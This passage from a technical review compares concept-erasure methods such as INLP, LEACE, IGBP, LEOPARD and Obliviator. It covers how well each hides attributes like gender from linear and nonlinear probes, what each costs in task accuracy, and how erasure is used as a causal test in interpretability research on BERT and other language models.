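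RLACE did no better on this measure. After RLACE removed one dimension, Ravfogel and colleagues trained two nonlinear probes, a network with 128 hidden units and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, whose decision boundary can be curved. Both predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers therefore advise feeding the projected vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

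The perfect score before erasure is expected because the labels come from each word's position along a single direction. More surprisingly, much of the gender information survives the removal of that direction. This is probably because male-biased words also share topics, and a nonlinear probe can recognise clusters of related words even when the two groups have the same average.

Measured leakage also depends on the choice of nonlinear probe. When Iskander and colleagues reran INLP on the same data, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel recovered gender 94.4% of the time, 9 percentage points more than the network in the original experiment.

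### Do nonlinear adversaries do better?

An adversary can be nonlinear, so adversarial training could in principle remove information that a linear projection misses, but the results so far are mixed. On the dialect tweets, a neural probe recovered less of the attribute after adversarial training than after INLP. On the biographies, gender was as easy to predict after training with an MLP adversary as with a linear one.

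*Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) varied the number of adversaries and their depth. The main task is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the hypotheses left clues in them, such as the word "never" in many contradictions. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can therefore find the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

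The adversaries are trained to predict the label from only the encoder's vector for the hypothesis. After training, Stacey and colleagues froze the encoder, trained 20 new probes and reported the best one's accuracy. With 2,048-dimensional vectors, the best probe scored 66% without an adversary, 62% with one and 53% with twenty. With 256-dimensional vectors, one adversary lowered the score from 65% to 44%, and using more than five did not help further.

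They then replaced the linear adversaries, the linear probes or both with networks of three layers.

| Adversaries | Probes | 512 numbers, five adversaries | 2,048 numbers, ten adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Linear | 44 | 56 |
| Linear | Nonlinear | 66 | 66 |
| Nonlinear | Linear | 55 | 61 |
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | 60 | 62 |

Linear adversaries have the same blind spot as linear projections. A nonlinear probe recovers 66% after training against them, as much as a linear probe recovers from vectors with no protection at all. Nonlinear adversaries reduce this by 4 to 6 points. (There is no score for a nonlinear probe on unprotected vectors, so the total effect of either kind is unclear.)

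However, nonlinear adversaries protect less well against linear probes. For the shorter vectors, leakage is 55% with nonlinear adversaries and 44% with linear ones. This should hardly happen if a deep adversary always found its best weights, because it can imitate almost anything a linear one does. The likely cause is that deeper adversaries are harder to train and fall further behind the encoder. Stacey and colleagues suggest that more of these deeper adversaries may be needed.

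In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust the adversary. In the notation of the adversarial objective, with entropy $H(z)$ for the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone sees the representation, the mutual information between the two satisfies

$$I\big(h(x);z\big)\;\ge\;H(z)-L\big(a(h(x)),z\big)$$

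Mutual information measures everything that any probe could learn about the attribute from the representation. The encoder raises the adversary's loss $L$, which lowers the right-hand side, but this is only a lower bound, so the mutual information can stay high. The two sides are equal only if the adversary is the best possible predictor.

Gupta and colleagues also found that standard scaling, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, can expose a hidden attribute. With some adversarially trained encoders, a classifier could not predict the attribute from the original vectors but could do so very easily after scaling, even if it was no more complex than the training adversary. The encoder had apparently shrunk the signal without deleting it, as may also have happened on the tweets. Some of these encoders led to less equal treatment of the groups than an ordinary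 network trained without regard to fairness.

### Traces in the dataset used to fit the projection

Johansson (2024) showed in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* that projection can hide an attribute in a different way. The problem arises when someone fits a projection on a whole dataset and then publishes the projected dataset.

Mean Projection makes the two groups' means equal. Suppose both means are then 0, and group A contains the values 2, −1 and −1. If the value 2 is left out, the mean of the rest of group A is −1. The value 2 is closer to group B's mean, so a classifier that picks the group with the nearest mean gets it wrong. The same happens with every other value, because leaving out a value moves its group's mean away from it. Johansson proves that this classifier gets every left-out example wrong, except when the example lies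 exactly on its group's mean, which produces a tie.

If the vectors had nothing to do with the labels, the classifier would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of zero is a strong pattern. Johansson found a similar pattern when using INLP to remove whether a product review was positive or negative. With word counts as vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on left-out reviews fell to zero almost immediately. With BERT vectors, accuracy also fell far below 50%, but this took more rounds, especially with more reviews.

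Projected examples also tend to lie closest to examples with the opposite label. Anti-clustering uses this by dividing the dataset into two sets so that the members of each are as different from one another as possible. When there were many more dimensions than examples, it often recovered the original groups perfectly without using labels. It even worked on random vectors unrelated to the labels, so the projection must have introduced the label information.

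This problem matters to anyone who wants to publish a cleaned dataset, but it does not affect every use of projection. Johansson notes that it disappears if the projection is fitted on separate data. He did not test adversarially trained encoders.

### Moving vectors to a network's boundary

To extend projection to nonlinear information, one can compute many features of each vector, such as $x^2$, and erase the attribute linearly in that larger space. Kernelized concept erasure (KCE) does this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are without computing the features explicitly. But it protects only against probes that are linear in those features. For example, two groups can have the same averages of $x$ and $x^2$ but different averages of $x^4$.

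Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), the method that Iskander and colleagues propose, uses a neural network in place of INLP's linear classifier. It trains a network $f$ whose output is positive for one group and negative for the other, then moves every vector towards the boundary where the output is zero:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ points in the direction in which the classifier's output rises fastest. For a linear classifier without a constant term, IGBP's step is exactly INLP's projection. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, so the step moves a vector to the decision boundary of the linear function for its region. IGBP then trains a new network on the moved vectors and repeats.

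In the example with one number, the network could be $f(x)=|x|-2$. The formula moves both 1 and 3 to 2, and both −1 and −3 to −2. Half of each group is then at 2 and half at −2, so no probe can tell the groups apart, but every number keeps its sign. A linear projection could hide the group only by setting every number to zero.

Gradient reversal favors representations that the network misclassifies with confidence, whereas IGBP moves vectors toward the network's decision boundary. It moves a vector further when the network's output is larger in magnitude relative to the gradient. Ordinary cross-entropy would barely move vectors that the network already classifies with confidence.

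The table shows a probe's accuracy on the protected attribute, using frozen BERT for the biographies and DeepMoji for the tweets.

| Method | GloVe, linear probe | GloVe, nonlinear | Biographies, nonlinear | Tweets, nonlinear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 75.7 |
| INLP | 55.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 62.3 |
| RLACE | 53.8 | 92.5 | 98.6 | 61.9 |
| KCE | 60.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 | 73.6 |
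| IGBP | 56.6 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 56.5 |

IGBP leaks much less to nonlinear probes than the other methods do, though the probes still perform well above chance on GloVe and the biographies. The linear methods remove about half of the nonlinear leakage on the tweets but almost none on the biographies.

On the biographies, IGBP lowers occupation accuracy from 79.9% to 78.8% and the TPR gap from 15.6 to 9.9 points. INLP lowers accuracy by 4 points and leaves a gap of 13.5. Using larger networks in IGBP narrowed the gap only slightly further. A practical drawback of IGBP is that each new input must pass through all the stored networks in turn. The comparison includes no adversarially trained encoder.

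### Spreading groups out or matching them

FaRM and its kernel version, KRaM, are based on rate-distortion theory, which describes how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors at a given precision. Vectors that spread out in many directions take more bits. Both methods train a network to transform the vectors so that those with the same attribute value spread out and no longer resemble one another.

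Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, object that such networks can damage unrelated information. Their own method, LEOPARD, goes back to an orthogonal projection but chooses it to make the groups' whole distributions match, where LEACE matches only the means. It measures the mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a kernel $k$, and with $u,u'$ drawn from one group and $v,v'$ from the other,

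$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(u,u')+\mathbb E\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(u,v)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if vectors are on average as similar across groups as within them. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions. LEOPARD lowers the MMD by taking gradient steps on a matrix, with a penalty that keeps the matrix close to a true projection. It works better after a first round of linear erasure with an orthogonal version of LEACE, because minimising the MMD alone does not reliably make the group means equal.

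The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The table gives the accuracy of a neural probe on the protected attribute and, after the slash, accuracy on the main task. Guessing gives 50% for gender in GloVe and dialect in the tweets, and 53.5% for gender in the biographies.

| Method | GloVe | Biographies | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 99.4 / 80.0 | 88.0 / 75.8 |
| FaRM | 52.7 | 58.8 / 55.6 | 53.7 / 73.9 |
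| KRaM | 53.7 | 56.4 / 51.4 | 53.7 / 73.9 |
| LEOPARD alone | 57.3 | 58.8 / 53.4 | 56.8 / 67.4 |
| LEOPARD after LEACE | 51.8 | 54.1 / 54.1 | 57.2 / 70.2 |
| The same, keeping more dimensions | not reported | 55.9 / 65.5 | not reported |

All three methods bring the neural probe's accuracy close to chance, but on the biographies they lose far more occupation accuracy than IGBP does. LEACE removes one of BERT's 768 dimensions to stop linear probes. LEOPARD removes 618 to bring the neural probe down to 55.9%, and occupation accuracy falls by more than 14 points. On the tweets, FaRM and KRaM keep more sentiment accuracy than LEOPARD and leak less, which Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute to the limits of a linear projection.

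Removing more information does not always improve fairness much. With 250 dimensions kept, LEOPARD has a TPR gap of 10.6 points on the biographies and an occupation accuracy of 70.1%. IGBP reached a slightly smaller gap with almost 9 points more accuracy, although it leaks more and the two studies used different setups.

Saillenfest and Lemberger did not include an adversarially trained encoder either, so their tables do not show how a well-tuned adversary would compare. They cite earlier work for the view that gradient reversal leaves protected information behind. In Johansson's results, the MMD between the groups fell with each round of INLP, while the labels of individual examples became easier to infer from their positions. A low MMD therefore does not make it safe to publish the vectors used to fit the projection.

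### Obliviator and the cost of each further step

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, comes closest to removing everything a nonlinear probe can find. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which looks for functions $f$ of the representation and $g$ of the attribute whose values covary, and adds up the squared covariances over all the separate patterns it finds. In the one-number example, $x$ does not covary with the group but $x^2$ does, so the HSIC is above zero. For $n$ examples, the estimate is

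$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

where $K$ contains the similarity of every pair of representations, $L$ the similarity of their attribute values, and $H$ subtracts the averages.

The functions $f$ and $g$ serve as the adversary. For a given kernel, the formula accounts for the best $f$ and $g$ exactly, so there is no need to train an adversary, which could lag behind the encoder. KCE also uses a kernel, but it erases information in the kernel's feature space. Obliviator applies the kernel to the vectors it will release, to try to prevent a probe from finding useful nonlinear features in them.

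Each round has two steps:

1. Train a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the HSIC high between its output and the vectors from before, and also with the task labels if they are available.
2. Among the functions of this output that do not covary with the attribute, find those that covary most with the information to be kept. Their values form the vectors for the next round.

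Because the process is gradual, one can measure both accuracies after each round and plot the trade-off between them. The table gives four points on such curves for the dialect tweets, at the same levels of skew as in the INLP experiment. Obliviator did not use the sentiment labels during erasure.

| Probe accuracy on dialect | Sentiment accuracy, 50% skew | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
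| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

When dialect and sentiment are unrelated, nearly complete erasure lowers sentiment accuracy by less than 1 point. At a skew of 80%, it lowers it by almost 15 points, and most of that loss comes after the probe's accuracy has dropped to 75%. A developer who needs only partial protection could therefore stop the erasure early.

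Computing time follows the same pattern. On frozen BERT vectors of the biographies, reducing the gender probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, but reducing it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds. On fine-tuned vectors, the final drop from 63% took more than an hour.

How much accuracy is lost also depends on the network that produced the vectors. With BERT, complete erasure of gender noticeably reduced occupation accuracy. With vectors from DeepSeek, a much larger language model, the loss was mild when Obliviator could use the occupation labels. So part of the conflict between hiding gender and predicting occupation comes from how BERT mixes the two, rather than from the biographies themselves.

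Complete erasure narrowed the TPR gap for frozen BERT from 0.157 to 0.046 but did not close it. A representation can be independent of gender across the whole dataset and still leak gender information within an occupation.

Of these benchmarks, only Obliviator's includes an adversarially trained encoder, Adversarial Scrubbing (AdS), which fine-tunes the language model against a classifier for the protected attribute. Akbari and colleagues plot AdS's results without listing the numbers, but they report how far the best baseline remained from chance. On fine-tuned BERT, the gap was 12 points for dialect in mention detection, 13 for dialect in sentiment classification, and 14 for gender in the biographies. AdS was therefore at least that far from chance in each case, while Obliviator reached or came close to chance on all three.

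These figures come from a harder test than most earlier ones. For each method, Akbari and colleagues trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines and took the highest accuracy. This may partly explain why FaRM and KRaM look weaker here than in the LEOPARD study, which used only one type of neural probe.

### Is general nonlinear erasure intractable?

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that guarding an attribute against all nonlinear adversaries is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data are generated. This must refer to erasers that keep useful information, since replacing every vector with the same one defeats all probes.

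The example with one number shows why knowledge of the data matters. Someone who knows that group A sits at ±1 and group B at ±3 can replace each number with its sign. Both groups then have the same distribution, and no probe can separate them. PEF, the method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, similarly maps the points of one group exactly onto those of the other in the paper's two-dimensional example. Nobody knows the true distributions of BERT vectors, so they have to be estimated from a sample.

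Simai and colleagues encode each vector in a form meant to be independent of the attribute, then train a decoder to reconstruct the original vector from that code and the attribute's value. If the code is exactly independent of the attribute, no probe, linear or nonlinear, can recover the attribute, and good reconstruction shows that the rest of the information survived. But the proof holds only under that independence, and training still has to achieve it, which is the hard part.

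Obliviator is the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading of the conjecture. It reduced the accuracy of a varied set of probes to about chance, kept useful task accuracy in several settings, and needed no model of how the biographies or tweets were generated. Deeper networks and random forests recovered no more of the erased attribute than the standard probes did.

However, it relies on Akbari and colleagues' assumption that any link between the vectors and the attribute is smooth, meaning that similar vectors tend to have similar attribute values. Without some such limit, a complicated enough function can always fit the attribute in a finite sample, even when there is no real link. A fully general adversary is not bound by that limit, so the result does not refute the strict form of the conjecture.

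A probe may fail because it was badly trained, so its failure doesn't prove that the attribute was erased. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues replaced Obliviator's many rounds with a single encoder of four hidden layers. Their neural probes performed at chance on its output, which would normally count as successful erasure, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel recovered the attribute with about 80% accuracy. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes reached about the same accuracy.

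## Erasure as an experiment on language models

Most of the comparisons so far measure what a probe can recover after an erasure. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their answers, also use erasure to find out whether a network relies on a concept. Probing cannot show this, because a network may encode a word's part of speech without using it. If researchers remove the concept and the network's behaviour hardly changes, the network probably did not need it. If its behaviour gets much worse, it may have relied on the concept, provided the removal did no other damage.

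Two papers from 2020 ran this experiment in different ways. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues) trained a second network against an adversary, while *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues) applied INLP to the original network's vectors.

### CausaLM trains a second network

Feder and colleagues wanted to measure how much a concept, such as the gender of the person in a text, affects a classifier built on BERT. Ideally one would rewrite each text so that only the concept changed, and compare the classifier's answers. Since that was hard to automate, they trained a second copy of BERT to ignore the concept, with the loss

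$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{words}}+\mathcal L_{\text{sentences}}+\mathcal L_{\text{control}}-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}$$

The first two terms are BERT's original training tasks, filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. The third trains the network to keep a control concept that might otherwise disappear too, such as race when the concept being erased is gender. The last is the adversary's loss, which acts through a gradient reversal layer.

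They then train one classifier on the original BERT and one on the new copy. If these give class probabilities $p(x_i)$ and $p'(x_i)$ for text $x_i$, the estimated effect of the concept is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert p(x_i)-p'(x_i)\big\rVert_1$$

where the norm adds up the absolute differences over the classes. Probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), for example, differ by 0.6.

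To test the estimates, Feder and colleagues generated from templates 33,738 sentences about people's moods. Swapping names and pronouns changes only the person's gender or race, so it shows the true effect of either on a mood classifier. They also ran INLP on the same data.

| Concept and its link to mood in the data | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, no link | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
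| Gender, strongest link | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, no link | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, strongest link | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are always within 0.04 of the true effect, while INLP's are always too high. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates because it has no control concepts to preserve. That can hardly explain the third row, where the names are random and race should be mostly unrelated to the rest of the sentence. The INLP estimate also compares two kinds of classifier, since the projected vectors went to the INLP code's default classifier. Some of the 0.591 may come from this change of classifier.

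CausaLM's close match is also partly luck. The true effect is the difference between the original classifier's answers to a sentence about a man and the same sentence about a woman. A classifier that ignores gender gives both sentences the same answer, and if that answer lies between the original two, its average distance from them is half the true effect. For gender with no link to mood, that distance would be 0.043, about a third of CausaLM's estimate. The test on adjectives in product and film reviews avoids this problem because the true effect is measured by deleting the adjectives. CausaLM estimated 0.385 where the true effect was 0.397, and 0.603 where it was 0.634.

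The adversary also seems to have worked better than in the biography experiments, because new classifiers could predict gender from the second network's vectors only slightly better than chance. The sentences come from 42 templates, though, so gender shows up in far fewer ways than in real biographies.

### Amnesic probing edits the original network

Elazar and colleagues rejected gradient reversal because it retrains the network, when they wanted to study the original one, and because Elazar and Goldberg had already found that it leaves information behind. Instead, they ran INLP on BERT's last-layer vectors and passed the resulting vectors to BERT's unchanged word-prediction layer.

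Removing hundreds of dimensions could harm any network, so the experiment includes two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage as INLP, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. The second gives the removed property back as an extra input and retrains the word-prediction layer. If accuracy does not recover, INLP has removed something else as well.

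The table shows results for text in which BERT can see the word it has to predict, which is why it starts at 94%.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (majority guess) | Word accuracy, before | Random directions removed | INLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
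| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The last two rows show most clearly why the method is useful. A probe easily finds phrase boundaries, but removing this information does not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score does not mean that a later part of the network uses the information.

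The best positive result is for coarse part of speech, where INLP lowers accuracy by 32 points and removing random directions lowers it by only 4. The result for grammatical relations, in the first row, is much weaker. INLP lowers accuracy by 87 points, but removing random directions already lowers it by 82, because either projection leaves only about 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions. The second control confirms the problem, since accuracy returns to only 73.8% for grammatical relations, compared with 97.3% for coarse part of speech.

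When Elazar and colleagues masked the word in BERT's input, INLP removed 820 directions to erase grammatical relations, which is more than the number of dimensions in the vectors. Both projections then left 4.67% accuracy, as one would expect from a network that gets the same vector every time.

When words were hidden from BERT, removing coarse part of speech reduced its accuracy most on grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often replaced a grammatical word with a noun or a verb. Such errors would be expected if the projection had removed part of speech, so they support the result more directly than the drop in overall accuracy does.

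### Scoring both methods on restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark with real counterfactual texts, which show what the author would have written if one thing had been different. The researchers started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change only what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, for example by removing all mention of the service. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts.

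A network predicts each review's star rating as five probabilities, $N(x)$. If $x'$ is the edited review, the true effect of the edit is $N(x')-N(x)$. An explanation method sees only $x$ and has to estimate this change. Its error over all pairs $D$ is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathrm{Dist}\big(N(x')-N(x),\;E(x)\big)$$

where $E(x)$ is the estimate. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two changes, with 0 for the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. The second compares only their sizes, and the third is the ordinary Euclidean distance between them. Lower is better on all three.

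| Method | BERT: direction | Size | Euclidean | GPT-2: direction | Size | Euclidean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random estimate | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

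The second row is a simple baseline that finds another real review with the same opinions as the edited one and uses the network's output for that review. S-Learner is a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the four opinions alone. Both usually beat CausaLM and INLP. INLP matches the best method on direction for BERT and RoBERTa, but its directions for GPT-2 are no better than random. Neither erasure method estimates the size of an effect better than the random estimate does.

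On a fourth network, an older recurrent one, CausaLM scored 1.00 on direction and 0.76 on the other two measures. A method that always predicted no change would produce this pattern, because its error would equal the size of the true effect. INLP's Euclidean error on this network was 0.79 and the similar-review baseline's was 0.86, so always predicting no change would have had a lower error than either. The Euclidean scores therefore don't reliably show which method explains a network best.

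The baselines have an advantage because they are given the opinion that the edit is meant to produce. CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing an opinion, not of changing it from praise to criticism. Abraham and colleagues think INLP's better directions on BERT may come from working on the original model, whereas CausaLM trains a new one.

Training a second network can still help explain the original. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains one to copy the original's behaviour on both real texts and approximate counterfactuals. The second network learns from examples of that behaviour, so training doesn't require an adversary to hide a concept.

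### Repeating amnesic probing with LEACE

The main weakness of amnesic probing was that INLP needed many rounds, which LEACE avoids. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags, editing one layer at a time and letting the later layers run as usual. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, almost half of the total, and a classifier could still predict the tags after INLP better than by always guessing the most common tag.

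INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues take the LEACE result as evidence that BERT uses part of speech mainly in layer 11, and argue that INLP removed too much for its result to be evidence about the concept.

However, Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect of INLP at layer 11 when the words were visible. They measured the loss from INLP minus the loss from removing the same number of random directions. The random control in the LEACE study removes only 18 directions, so it cannot correct for the general damage of removing 360. The different peak for INLP may therefore come from the control as much as from the projection. The setting also matters, since Elazar and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12 when the words were hidden.

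*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP, LEACE and Mean Projection using both of the original controls. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than INLP. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, such a result provides no evidence that the network uses the property. Random directions never did more harm than LEACE or Mean Projection. When the researchers gave the property back, accuracy also recovered better after these two methods than after INLP. LEACE and Mean Projection performed so similarly that the paper recommends starting with Mean Projection, which is faster to compute.

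### Concept scrubbing

No linear projection applied to a single layer can stop later layers from turning nonlinear traces of the concept back into linear ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

Belrose and colleagues erase the concept at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, edit its vectors, pass the edited vectors through the next layer, and fit LEACE again on the output. Each edit changes the vectors that all later layers receive, so projections fitted separately on the original network could miss part of the concept when applied together.

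They scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, using about 4 million tokens (words or word fragments) to fit the projections and another 4 million to test. The table gives bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

| | LLaMA 7B | 13B | 30B | Pythia 160M | 1.4B | 6.9B | 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
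| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

SAL, or spectral attribute removal, also hides part of speech from every linear classifier, but it ignores correlations between features and so makes a larger edit. On LLaMA 7B it raises the error by 2.55 bits, compared with 1.04 for LEACE. Both remove the same linear information, so the extra 1.51 bits must be a side effect of how SAL removes it. Belrose and colleagues point out that anyone using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

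The same reasoning applies to LEACE. The last row shows the error of a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each token is. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models do worse than this predictor. Losing part of speech can't make token frequencies less useful, so some of the increase in error must come from feeding the later layers vectors they cannot handle. LEACE's estimate is better than SAL's but probably still too high, at least for those models.

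### How good are the reasons for preferring projection?

The best reason to prefer projection here is that it leaves the network's weights unchanged. CausaLM compares the original network with one retrained to remove a concept. A small difference between them could mean that the original never used the concept, or that the retrained network learned to use other clues instead. Retraining also changes every layer at once, which makes it hard to tell where the original network used the concept.

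Amnesic probing leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the model can still behave abnormally because its later layers were not trained on projected vectors and cannot adjust to them. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the concept with the effect of unfamiliar input, while in CausaLM it combines the loss of the concept with whatever the second network learned instead. Keeping the edit small reduces the effect of unfamiliar input but doesn't remove it.

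LEACE offers a useful guarantee of linear erasure that adversarial training does not, but a transformer layer applies nonlinear functions to its input and could still use nonlinear traces of the concept. If scrubbing a concept has no effect, that shows only that the model does not need the linear part. If scrubbing does have an effect, the cause may be the removal of a correlated property, as Kumar and colleagues showed for classifiers that never used the removed attribute.

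A random projection, which has no obvious equivalent in adversarial training, controls well for the number of dimensions removed but less well for the size of the edit. LLaMA 7B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so 17 random directions contain on average about 0.4% of their variance. The directions that encode part of speech probably contain far more. The random row in the scrubbing table shows that removing a few arbitrary directions is harmless, which would be true of almost any trained model of this size. A stricter control would remove the same amount of variance, or a different concept that the model encodes equally strongly.

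Computational efficiency matters more here than in most fairness work. Testing six properties at each of BERT's 12 layers takes 72 experiments, and adversarial training would need a separate run for each. LEACE's edits are also small enough to apply at every layer at once, whereas applying INLP at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish, according to Belrose and colleagues. This scrubbing can still take up to 500 gigabytes of storage if all the intermediate vectors are saved, or more computation if they aren't.

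### Changing a concept instead of removing it

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) question whether researchers should remove concepts at all. They compare INLP and RLACE with methods that change a concept's value, for example from singular to plural. One of these, AlterRep, finds directions with INLP, then pushes each vector to the other side of the classifier's boundary. Three others make small changes to a vector until a nonlinear probe predicts the new value.

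The test uses BERT and sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject, as in "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target is the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), while the number of the other noun ("keys") should stay the same. Canby and colleagues train separate validation probes for the two properties, on data in which the properties are unrelated.

They score an intervention on completeness, which is how close the probe for the target comes to the intended answer, and selectivity, which is how little the probe for the other noun changes. Reliability combines the two as a harmonic mean,

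$$R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

so doing nothing scores badly despite its perfect selectivity. After removal, the intended answer is complete uncertainty. If the probe gives probability $p$ to "plural", completeness is $1-2\,|p-\tfrac12|$.

Every method that changes an attribute's value was more complete and more reliable than INLP and RLACE at every layer, although no method was reliable at all layers. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. Canby and colleagues conclude that the most serious criticisms of causal probing apply mainly to methods that remove the attribute.

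Their completeness score can be low even when the information is gone, as the two-group example that distinguished INLP, RLACE and LEACE shows. The best linear probe for the original vectors uses the score $5.56x_1-4.44x_2$. RLACE sets $x_1$ to zero, which reduces the probe's score to $-4.44x_2$. The probe is then right half the time, as it should be after a successful erasure, but it is usually confident, so average completeness is only about 0.23. LEACE replaces $x_1$ with $0.8x_2$, which makes the probe's score zero for every vector and completeness 1.

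The stricter requirement makes sense for this kind of experiment because BERT's later layers are fixed, like the probe. After RLACE, they might act on a confident but random value, and the change in behaviour would not show what BERT does without the concept. Canby and colleagues tested neither LEACE, which might do better than the two removal methods they used, nor a network trained against an adversary.

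*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores on Llama 3 8B and a small Pythia model. Its main comparison covers a new method, AlterRep and two of the methods based on nonlinear probes, but includes no removal method.

### How far projection has replaced adversarial training

In research on the internals of language models, projection has largely replaced adversarial removal. The 2025 study of amnesic probing considers only projections. Pont and Garth use LEACE to measure how much two concepts overlap in a network, by erasing one and checking how much harder the other becomes to predict. This would be impractical if every erasure required training a network.

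Fairness research has only partly replaced adversarial baselines. Shi and colleagues' 2025 comparison and Akbari and colleagues' 2026 benchmark both include them, while *MUtE* and Saillenfest and Lemberger's study, from the same two years, do not. These four papers are not a systematic sample, but they show that adversarial baselines have not disappeared.

*C²U in RAG* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) edits the vectors of search queries so that a system retrieves fewer documents about an unwanted concept. Its baselines include two projection methods, INLP and LEACE, and an adversarial method that trains a transformation of the query with gradient reversal. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over five datasets.

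| Method | Fall in unwanted results for queries that seek them | Loss of correct results for other queries | Rise in unwanted results for other queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | 5.7 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| LEACE | 9.1 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| Gradient reversal | 25.2 | 29.2 | 36.3 |

Of the three methods, gradient reversal suppresses unwanted documents the most, but it badly disrupts unrelated searches. Duan and colleagues describe this baseline as their own adaptation, not an official reproduction, so the result is weak evidence of what a carefully tuned adversary could do. All three methods also made unwanted documents more common in unrelated searches, so even a small linear edit can have side effects when the document vectors are unchanged.

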